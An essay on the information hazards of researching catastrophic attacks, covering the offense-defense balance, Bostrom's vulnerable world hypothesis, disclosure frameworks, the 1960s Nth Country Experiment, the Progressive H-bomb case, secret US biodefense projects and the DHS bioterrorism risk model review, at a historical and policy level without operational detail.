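# Information hazards of researching which catastrophic attacks are possible

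## Why measuring attack against defense produces attack knowledge

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and people who study biological weapons, computer security and advanced AI now use it for a problem their fields share. Defenders have to understand an attack before they can protect against it, and an attacker can use the same understanding.

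The difficulty is worst when researchers ask whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend. Scholars of international relations call this the offense-defense balance. It affects how the world could stay safe once advanced AI has made powerful technologies cheap. If defense is easier, many independent countries, companies and individuals might each manage to protect themselves. But if attack is easier and one success would be a catastrophe, some central authority may have to stop anyone from trying. People would like to know the balance before the technologies arrive, but to compare the best attack with the best defense, they have to look for the best attack.

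A team comparing attack with defense would list the possible attacks and defenses and estimate what each would cost. If an affordable defense defeats every attack on the list, the team can announce that result with little risk. If one attack defeats every defense, the team now has a written description of that attack. A government would need this finding more than any other the team could make, but it is also the most dangerous one to have written down.

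The 2026 essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* treats the balance as the ratio of what an attacker spends to what the defender spends on protection. In its invented example, a country would have to spend three times as much to seize half of its mountainous neighbor as the neighbor spends to hold it, a ratio of 3 to 1 in favor of defense. If the country wants the whole territory, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, because the neighbor's small population can't cover all of it. The ratio changes again if the neighbor is the attacker. A technology therefore has no single balance, and a rough answer would be safer to hold but of limited use. A usable answer has to specify who attacks whom, with what, and for what purpose, and each of these details brings the analyst a little closer to a plan.

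Researchers may also drift toward the attacking side without anyone having decided that they should. For *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), the researchers went through 16 survey papers on the security of AI systems and counted what they cited. Eleven cited more attack papers than defense papers, and the most lopsided surveys were all about one class of attack. Defensive work in those areas tended to come later, as a reaction. (Most of these attacks are far from catastrophic, so the count is evidence about researchers' habits and not about weapons.)

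### What hangs on the answer

The most serious reason for wanting to know comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

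The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing what the law forbids, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

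Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could have made one from common household things. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have spread the discovery. Anyone who finds a catastrophic attack today and wants to warn people about it faces much the same problem.

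Bostrom thinks that speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones would buy such a world time, but wouldn't solve the cases where destruction keeps the advantage "even at technological maturity". The only general remedies he finds for those cases are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and he pictures the policing with every citizen wearing a camera and microphone around the neck. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It therefore matters a great deal whether attack or defense has the advantage once the relevant technologies are close to fully developed, though whether anyone can know this in advance is a separate question. Wrongly concluding that attack wins could lead people to accept surveillance they don't need, and the opposite mistake could lead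 to the destruction of civilization.

An exchange on an internet forum shows how people argue about attack and defense without attack knowledge. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that a single cheap weapon with no defense against it would defeat any plan to spread advanced AI widely so that everyone can defend themselves. A central authority (the United States and China, in the post) would have to control the dangerous capabilities before they spread. A commenter disputes nearly every point, arguing that bioweapons are slow, drone swarms can stop other drone swarms, no terrorist cell could defeat an army, and rulers who hold all the means of violence abuse the people under them. Much of the disagreement is about what particular future weapons could do, which neither writer knows.

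### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the many ways true information can do harm, from film spoilers to knowing too much for one's own safety. Three of its categories cover most of what a study of attacks can reveal, and a school exam can illustrate all three.

An exam's answer sheet is a data hazard because it contains specific details that create a risk if they get out. A pupil who mentions only that the teacher likes to reuse old questions creates an idea hazard, since classmates can work out the details from the general idea. Bostrom notes that with weapons, merely demonstrating that something is possible can start others on the way to copying it. An attention hazard draws people to information that is already available. For example, if old exam papers have sat unread in the school library for years, a notice forbidding pupils to consult them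 may prompt many to look.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) connects two weapons programs with attention hazards. The Geneva protocols publicly renounced biological weapons, and Japan inferred from this that Western powers thought such weapons useful. It went on to develop them and used them in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda began a bioterror program after American officials had shown how much bioterrorism worried them. An adversary has to find a good attack among countless options, so a ranking of the gravest threats saves a lot of searching. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders become at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

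Trying to conceal information can have the same effect, because someone who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it didn't exist, since ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers.

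A "hazard" is a risk of harm, not a harm that has happened or is certain to happen. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests saying "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but the possibility seems worth keeping in mind. Without this distinction, the label "information hazard" would apply to all of biology and be useless.

Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear line separates safe biological information from dangerous information. Most of it is to some degree dual-use, meaning that its results can be used both to protect and to harm, and most of it adds a little to what is already public. The danger also depends on who might use the information. A discovery that is easy to make can circulate freely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably have it already. But if they are many and unskilled,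 publishing it may help them past a difficulty that would have stopped most of them.

They compare an attack to a puzzle and a single finding to one of its pieces. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece can be an experimental result or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Uncertainty about the hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

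The mousepox case discussed by Lewis and colleagues shows how much sensible people can disagree about publishing dangerous results. In 2001, Australian scientists working on the control of mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which kills about 30% of the people it infects. The Australian government leaned toward publication, largely because another group might otherwise make something similar without seeing the danger. Some critics said the paper should never have appeared, and others said the result was predictable and nobody should have done the work. Still others thanked the scientists for showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough. Lewis and colleagues conclude from this and other cases that scientists should look for hazards before the work begins, ask how much a result would help good and bad actors,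 and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

### Who gains when a result comes out

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks down into steps the judgment of how much a result would help attackers and defenders. A dispute about AI prompted the paper. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, because it feared they would be used for fake news and fake reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Many critics also used arguments from that field, saying that bad actors would build such models anyway and that defenders needed them for study. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to find out whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for other kinds of knowledge.

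They begin with the attacker, and with what they call counterfactual possession: would the attacker have got hold of the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it or by hearing of it from other attackers? The likelier that is, the less harm publication does. Researchers often add that some other laboratory will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this, and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. (If everyone publishes because someone else is about to, the prediction makes itself true.)

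The second step is to ask whether attackers can use the result. That depends on whether they read and understand the work, whether it is sufficient by itself or useless without a lot of money, equipment and skill, and how easily knowledge meant for defense can be used for attack. An attacker can learn from the design of a detector what to avoid, for instance. Taken together, the two steps imply that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the result but not capable enough to have found it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A deep insight helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, while finished code helps people who could never have written it.

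For defenders, as for attackers, the first two questions are whether they would have known anyway and whether they can use what they learn. A warning is worth much more when the attack was one of many hidden possibilities than when everyone could already see the only way to misuse the technology. The next three questions are how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and, if so, what it will take to get it to everyone who needs it. A company can change its own website in one place, but a new kind of door lock has to go into millions of doors.

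The net effect on security is the defenders' gain minus the attackers' gain, and it is larger, for better or worse, when the potential misuse is more harmful. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing these gains for each possible form of release, from basic insights through detailed results to easy-to-use tools. They exclude benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so a result could be worth publishing even if their comparison shows a net harm to security.

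Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders a lot and attackers little, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically over the internet. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw without disclosure, because there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The defenders' advantage depends on speed, though, and *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) urgently calls for faster repair and large-scale coordinated patching because the time left before adversaries exploit known flaws is shrinking.

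Attack knowledge is less useful to defenders outside software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels, for which he knew "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing weaknesses was normal in computer security, but locks can't be fixed by sending out a patch, as software can. Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons has almost no defensive use. The blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

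Biology falls somewhere in between, depending on the pathogen. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (HIV still has no vaccine), so publishing research on them loses its main way of protecting people. If scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, the same framework may favor publishing. Publication can also help defenders in ways other than treatment. Supporters of publishing gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, argued that the results would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that finds offense currently favored in biosecurity, and warns that even well-meant defensive work with AI could make matters worse. One study is weak evidence about a whole field, but there is no reason to assume that the rule from software holds in biology.

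### Three ways of holding something back

Between publishing everything and refusing to look, researchers have three kinds of restraint available.

Abstraction means studying an attack through general quantities or proxies, so that nobody, including the researchers, produces its working details. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The collection won't teach anyone to break into a computer, but it also doesn't measure the ratio of attack to defense. Experiments can be abstract too. Some uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without an aid such as an AI model, replace the dangerous task with a harmless one. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises people who find a gap in the tools that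 screen orders for synthetic DNA to report it after taking as few steps as possible toward a real biological hazard. Abstraction prevents data hazards, but idea hazards and attention hazards remain, because readers can still learn from an abstract study that a certain kind of attack would work.

Compartmentalization means dividing the knowledge so that each person holds only the part they need. The details now exist, but most people working on them never see the whole, and a theft or a careless employee can expose only a fragment. Somebody still has to combine the parts to reach a conclusion, and that person sees everything. The puzzle comparison also suggests that the compartments are very unequal, with most of the danger in the hardest piece.

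Non-publication means that researchers do the work in full and keep the result among themselves or share it with a government. This hides the result from attackers, but also from other scientists who might find a mistake in it and defenders who might find a remedy. It also depends on every holder keeping the secret. Bostrom points out that when many people can each release something, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. If twenty people know a secret and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of publishing it, the chance that it comes out is about 64%. Even if nobody releases the result, someone else may discover it independently, and Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best.

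All three come in degrees, and researchers can combine them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a spectrum of "structured access" for scientific work done by AI systems, with wide collaboration on most things and limits on anything that could spread dangerous capabilities.

### The case for openness

Many security experts think that this kind of restraint does more harm than good. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) compared the computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime poster slogan "loose lips sink ships." According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he argued that each suits its own setting. Flaws in widely used software are hard to keep secret, and programmers who hear about them will fix them, but an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it has laid its mines.

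Advocates of openness argue first that attackers will find the attacks anyway. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that a second party independently rediscovered 12.7% of the software flaws in its data, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates were between 1% and 9%, so the argument is stronger than people used to think, but most flaws in the data were still not rediscovered. The true rate is presumably higher, by an unknown amount, because attackers don't report what they find. These figures also don't measure how often someone would rediscover a biological result, which may take a laboratory and years of training.

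The other half of the argument is that secrecy mostly hurts defenders, and the best evidence for this does come from biology. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium and contradicted the original report, both on how different the toxin was and on whether existing antitoxins worked, so secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake. Lewis and colleagues judge that wider disclosure might have been better here, but note that the worst case was a new weapon of terror and not a global catastrophe. They would ask for stronger reasons before publishing the mousepox result,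 where the worst case was modified smallpox.

A more recent version of the view comes from people who want defenders to produce more attack knowledge themselves. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that existing defensive tools find flaws but struggle to predict how attacks will occur, and that defenders with AI agents that can attack could model their opponents at scale and first repair the flaws those opponents are most likely to exploit. This seems right for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can usually fix it. The argument applies to other fields only to the extent that they have something like a patch, and a world in which attack wins at technological maturity by definition has too few patches.

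One argument for openness doesn't depend on patches. Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, which *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* summarizes and examines, that the long-term harm of secrecy outweighs its benefits even for a country competing with adversaries over technology. Part of the reason, according to a passage that Bostrom quotes, is that people with access to secrets draw status and power from that access, and so tend to see danger in any publication. The magazine *The Progressive* acted on a similar belief in the late 1970s, when it decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, held that the power of a few experts to put subjects off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. The objection would apply fully to a government that demanded sweeping surveillance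 powers because of an attack it refused to describe, since its citizens couldn't check that the attack was real.

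## Secret government tests of whether a small group could build a weapon

In the spring of 1964, before China had tested its first bomb, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. Officials had worried for years about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further states would get the bomb. President Kennedy had spoken in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The laboratory ran the test, called the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether secrecy about weapon design was holding anyone back, which partly determined how likely that spread was.

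### Three physicists and a library

Most of what the public knows about the experiment comes from government records that the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, got declassified and published. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates when they started. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They had to produce a "credible" weapon design with a "militarily significant" yield. The rules didn't define "militarily significant", but a few such weapons were supposed to give a small nation real weight in its foreign relations. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid classified information.

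To keep its own secrets from the physicists, the laboratory separated them from the rest of the staff and let them communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression could give something away. The laboratory also had to keep the physicists' work secret. Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only library books, so the physicists needed security clearances to hold what they wrote.

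They finished their final draft in December 1966, and in April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test", with no explosion. According to a later State Department notice, three physicists with doctorates, working part-time, had achieved a workable design in about three years. Dobson and Selden did not learn that their design was workable until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them, as Dobson remembered it, that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

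Until the summer of 1968, the two men toured government offices, including the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department, and presented their work in the style of a television news program. Their final version left out much of the physics and focused on basic ideas and the reasons for their decisions. Everyone in the audience needed a clearance. Frank told them that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded.

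Those two facts were most of what a policymaker could use. If capable newcomers could design a bomb from published work, a government could not count on keeping blueprints secret to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and had to rely more on controlling the material that goes into them. People could follow that argument without seeing the design, but the laboratory could not have concluded that the task was possible unless someone had produced one. That design then had to stay secret for as long as it would work.

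A yes without details can also be misunderstood. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory had chosen people from the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had the laboratory's computers, and they had two decades of literature that the wartime designers at Los Alamos had lacked. They built nothing, so the experiment shows only that a small group could design a weapon, not that it could build one. An appendix to their report estimated that a small country's weapons complex would employ several hundred people and that its greatest expense would be the nuclear material. Asked decades later about terrorists, Selden thought it possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

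The Department of Energy released part of the experiment's summary report in 1995, after a freedom-of-information request. The experiment became widely known only in 2003, when two journalists interviewed the participants and *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) put the report in context. The department had removed the conclusions about how practicable the design was because, according to Burr, it did not want to increase anyone's confidence that they could do the same. It had also removed the entire reading list. Every item on the list was public, but choosing the useful ones from a whole library was a large part of the physicists' work, so the list as a whole was more dangerous than any single item on it.

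A small group's success probably revealed little by the 1960s. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that the big secret had been "that the thing went off", which everyone had known since Hiroshima.

The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the experiment was a success. The report includes a critique of the design by two specialists, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, but the Nuclear Museum points out that redactions leave the nature of their criticism unclear. In one objection that was not redacted, they noted that the physicists had picked their approach partly because they found it scientifically appealing, whereas the government of a real Nth country might have cared more about quick results. People who stand in for an adversary bring their own preferences, and so may those who now run trials of how much AI models help novices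 with dangerous work.

### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

Unlike Dobson and Selden, Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article for *The Progressive*, had not accepted the government's rules before he started. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They answered that much of it was Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapon secrets, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government asked a court to stop publication.

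In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued before Judge Warren that it could censor even information from public sources if someone had compiled it in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the article's contents, and that other nations already had the information or could get it.

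Warren did not have to accept the government's claim in full, because he found that some of the article's concepts were not public at all. But he also thought that compiling public facts could be dangerous. An author has to know which facts matter, ask the right questions and guess well, and a reader of the finished article can skip all of that. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. It might still save a medium-sized country some time by steering it away from blind alleys. (He mentioned a French team of the late 1930s that overlooked an idea which now seems elementary. For about a year, no other physicist noticed.)

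Judge Warren decided the case on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in thermonuclear war. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. On its own, the argument from disparity is too broad, because it would justify suppressing nearly anything whose worst case was terrible, however unlikely. Warren also required the harm to be grave, direct and immediate, but he had only the conflicting statements of experts to judge that by. He had considered appointing his own experts, but decided that they would merely add more opinions.

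He first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction, which was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history.

According to Parker (2009), also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at another national laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then a private citizen, Charles Hansen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government dropped the case, an appeals court canceled the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

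No higher court ever ruled on whether the state may suppress what someone has put together from open sources. Parker notes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent, so an American government might win such a case again. But winning did the government little good, because the lawsuit drew attention to the subject. Warren also wrote in the published findings that the article was more accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature, which signalled its value to any country looking for the secret.

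The Federation of American Scientists, one of the groups in the case, told the judge that recombinant DNA, then a new technique, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

### A factory, a bomblet and a strain of anthrax

Twenty years later the United States was running secret tests in biology. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. In the 1990s defectors revealed how large the Soviet and Iraqi programs had been, and American officials realized they knew rather little about how such weapons worked. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in *The New York Times* on September 4, reported on three projects meant to help them learn more.

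The test most like the Nth Country Experiment was Project Bacchus, though the newspaper didn't use that name. A Defense Department agency wanted to know whether a terrorist or a hostile state could set up a germ factory from things anyone can buy. Its experts assembled one in the Nevada desert and ran it with a harmless substance that behaves much like the germs used in weapons. Officials said the project showed how easily someone could build a plant able to produce pounds of deadly germs.

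Clear Vision, a CIA project that began in 1997, dealt with delivery. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb, and wanted to know how much damage the bomb could do. After its spies failed to find or buy one, the agency had a replica built. Battelle, a military contractor, tested how well the replica dispersed its contents in different atmospheric conditions, again with simulants. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts it would have needed to work as a weapon.

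Project Jefferson was a plan to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically altered. They disclosed the work in 1995 and later reported that Russia's vaccine did not protect hamsters against the strain. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers with a different vaccine and needed to know whether it would work against the strain. The Russians promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA planned to make the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report of an adversary trying to weaponize it. The Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan in 2001 and was waiting for final approval when the press reported on it.

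Simulants work for only some of these tests. A harmless substance can share the physical properties that determine whether equipment runs or a device makes a fine mist. Jefferson could not have used a stand-in, because whether a vaccine stops a particular strain depends on that strain. Using a simulant also doesn't make the knowledge harmless, since the people who built the Nevada plant still learned how to build a germ factory.

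### The treaty and its two clauses

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a country may keep some for work on vaccines. A separate clause bans countries from developing or acquiring weapons or equipment meant for using germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and it has no exception for protective work.

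Clear Vision's critics relied on that difference. According to Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), a detailed critique of this line of research, the legal scholars among them argued that the clause on germs requires a judgment about intent, but the clause on weapons is unconditional. Otherwise, they reasoned, a cheating country could collect every component of a biological weapon and call it defensive research. Miller and colleagues reported that a State Department official took the same strict view, and that another official said "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb."

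Lawyers at the CIA and the White House thought the work was legal because its purpose was defensive. The treaty's wording gives their view some support, since the clause on weapons mentions hostile purposes and the CIA had not built its replica to attack anyone. But the replica copied a Soviet design that was meant for hostile use. Officials debated the question again after the tests ended in 2000 and reached no agreement. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, thought the secret research "foolish, but not illegal", and said that the government should do such experiments openly.

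Earlier American policy doesn't settle the question either. A 1969 White House memorandum allowed offensive research on biological agents where defense required it, but didn't specify what kinds. Another, from 1975, listed the activities the treaty permitted. Tucker notes that the list included "vulnerability studies" but not creating new pathogens or new ways to weaponize them, and concludes that the secret projects clearly went beyond it.

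The Bush administration denied wrongdoing. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the United States had complied with the treaty in all instances, according to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), and the White House spokesman called the research purely defensive, as RFE/RL (2001) reported. Officials could also point to a real need for it, because a defender who learns only from the first attack that an adversary's germ defeats the vaccine will have nothing ready.

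The CIA said that it had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate committees of Congress, but former officials told Miller and colleagues that the White House had not known the full extent of the research. Nobody had told the White House about the Nevada factory, and nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programs, despite his intense interest in germ weapons. The compartmentalization meant to keep spies from learning the full extent of the work seems to have kept the president from learning it. Each project had a defensible purpose, but together a replica bomb, a germ factory and a stronger strain of anthrax look like the beginnings of an arsenal. Some of the officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same.

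### How defensive secrets can start an arms race

Tucker's main objection is that such research can create the threat it is meant to guard against. International relations scholars call the general problem a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes other states less secure.

A government worried about a new kind of germ weapon might make a sample to test its defenses. The organisms, equipment and skills are largely those a weapons program would use, and the work is defensive mostly because of the intention behind it. Foreign governments can't observe that intention, and believing a false assurance could be disastrous for them, so they judge the program by what it could do. If the work was secret and they learn of it from a newspaper, they trust the assurances even less. Some of them may then start similar research so as not to fall behind. They may also mean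 it defensively, but such programs can keep growing regardless of their original purpose. If the first government discovers this research, it may conclude that it was right to worry and expand its own.

American officials had good reason to know that such assurances are unreliable, because the Soviet Union and Iraq had both insisted that their programs were defensive. Parties to the treaty exchange annual declarations about their biodefense work. The United States had long presented its declarations as a model for others, but it weakened its own assurances by leaving the three projects out.

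In the summer of 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have made countries declare certain biodefense sites and open them to inspection. Officials told Miller and colleagues that a significant reason was the need to keep projects like these tests secret. They feared that inspections would show adversaries America's most serious vulnerabilities. This fear of an attention hazard was reasonable, but the secrecy around research into the threat helped defeat a plan for detecting it elsewhere.

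There is much less evidence that other countries responded with similar programs. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found little response abroad to the revelations, though a list of press reports compiled by the Acronym Institute (2001) includes one headlined "US anthrax plan worries Russians". The September 11 attacks came a week after the story and drew governments' attention away from it, and a country that did start a program in response would be very unlikely to announce it. *United States Biodefense, International Law, and the Problem of Intent* concludes that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately spreading disease. The mechanism is plausible, but none of these writers identifies a program that began because of Bacchus, Clear Vision or Jefferson.

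Tucker also objects that analysts who invent future weapons tend to assume that the enemy would approach the problem as they would. This objection would hold even if no foreign government ever found out about the work. He calls the tendency "mirror-imaging", and Eby and Germain had noticed something like it at Livermore. As far as the public record showed in 2004, al-Qaeda's biological efforts were rudimentary and limited to standard agents, so a laboratory working on exotic engineered germs was probably preparing for the wrong attack.

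His other objection is that the germs and the knowledge could leak, most likely through a trusted insider. When he wrote, nobody had identified the person who mailed anthrax spores to American targets in fall 2001, but the quality of the material suggested someone with experience inside the biodefense establishment. More secrecy would not have helped much against such a person.

Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed a threat analysis office at the Department of Homeland Security, described a narrower program than critics had feared. He said the department's new biodefense center would not enhance organisms for "what-if" studies, but might test an enhanced germ if validated information indicated that someone else had already made one. Tucker accepted that such tests could occasionally be necessary, but wanted the president to authorize each one after a review by several agencies. He also asked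 the president to publicly renounce any work beyond that, and proposed spending the money on treatments that work against many germs and on developing new treatments faster.

He also wanted the United States to list all its biodefense projects, including classified ones, in its annual declarations, but leave out the sensitive technical details. Livermore did something similar in the 1960s, when it disclosed its success but kept the design secret. A list of projects would reveal more, because it would show what the government is afraid of. But it would have spared Washington the embarrassment of other countries learning about a replica bomb from the press.

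### Reviewing a secret model

Some secret research on attacks uses computer models rather than a laboratory. In 2004 President Bush ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security completed the first in 2006. It used a set of linked computer models to rank 28 disease agents by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. Battelle, the contractor that had tested the replica bomblet, did the work. The report was originally secret. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review it, and the council appointed a committee of 13.

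The committee unanimously found the model inadequate. Five members summarized the reasons in a separate commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Their main complaint was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. It divided an attack into steps, such as choosing a target, choosing a germ and obtaining it. It then multiplied together experts' estimates of the probability of each step, and multiplied the result by the expected harm. If a plot involves five choices and the experts give each a chance of one in ten, the whole plot has a chance of one in 100,000. Even if it would kill 3,000 people, it counts for only 0.03 expected deaths. Parnell and colleagues argue that the model would have dismissed the September 11 attacks in this way.

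The multiplication isn't wrong in itself, because thousands of other possible plots make up the rest of the risk. But terrorists look at the defenses and pick a gap rather than choosing at random, so the probabilities change as soon as the government acts on the ranking. The committee wanted the analysis to work out what the attacker would choose instead of starting from an estimate of it.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that the models of how disease would spread needed numbers that nobody had for any germ on the list, which made the results look far more precise than they were. The model's intended users couldn't easily see its assumptions or try other scenarios. The report also found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results".

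The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) accepted most of the committee's conclusions as technically supported, but disputed the overall verdict and the four recommendations and alleged errors behind it. The department's probabilities came from intelligence analysts who, it said, had already considered the terrorists' goals, and a committee member had defended that possibility at a meeting in 2007. The department objected that the committee's alternatives assumed that terrorists always know which choice will do the most damage, which even the government's own models couldn't always predict. It said that a simpler analysis run alongside the main one had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. It conceded only one of the alleged errors, which it said had not affected the results.

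The point about all-knowing terrorists is good, but it doesn't justify using fixed probabilities. Analysts who reduce everything they know about an enemy to a single number can't show a user how that enemy would react to a new vaccine.

The two sides also disagreed about when the committee had received the full 2006 report. The committee's interim report, published in 2007, was fairly mild, and the department took it to mean that the method was adequate but incomplete. The committee said its final verdict was harsher because it had received the full 2006 report only after the interim one came out. The department replied that its security records showed copies going to the chairman and another member in October 2006.

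Other scientists usually settle a dispute like this by repeating the work, as eventually happened with the botulinum toxin. But no outsider could run the department's model to see whether the errors had distorted the ranking. The few people with access were mostly the model's makers, the officials who had paid for it, and the committee. The department also saw the criticism eight months before the public did, because the committee had to submit its draft for a security review in January 2008. The department's staff used the review to contest some of the draft's scientific conclusions as well. The National Research Council acknowledges that the committee revised a few statements after the review because readers might have misinterpreted them.

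Correction was possible despite the secrecy, since the department had itself requested the review and published its objections. But correction was slow and depended on the department's cooperation. The department had prepared its 2008 assessment before the review appeared, and Parnell and colleagues say that none of the changes in that assessment would have altered the committee's findings. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (October 2008), the Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions of the assessment, which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

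## The H5N1 experiments and the rules that followed

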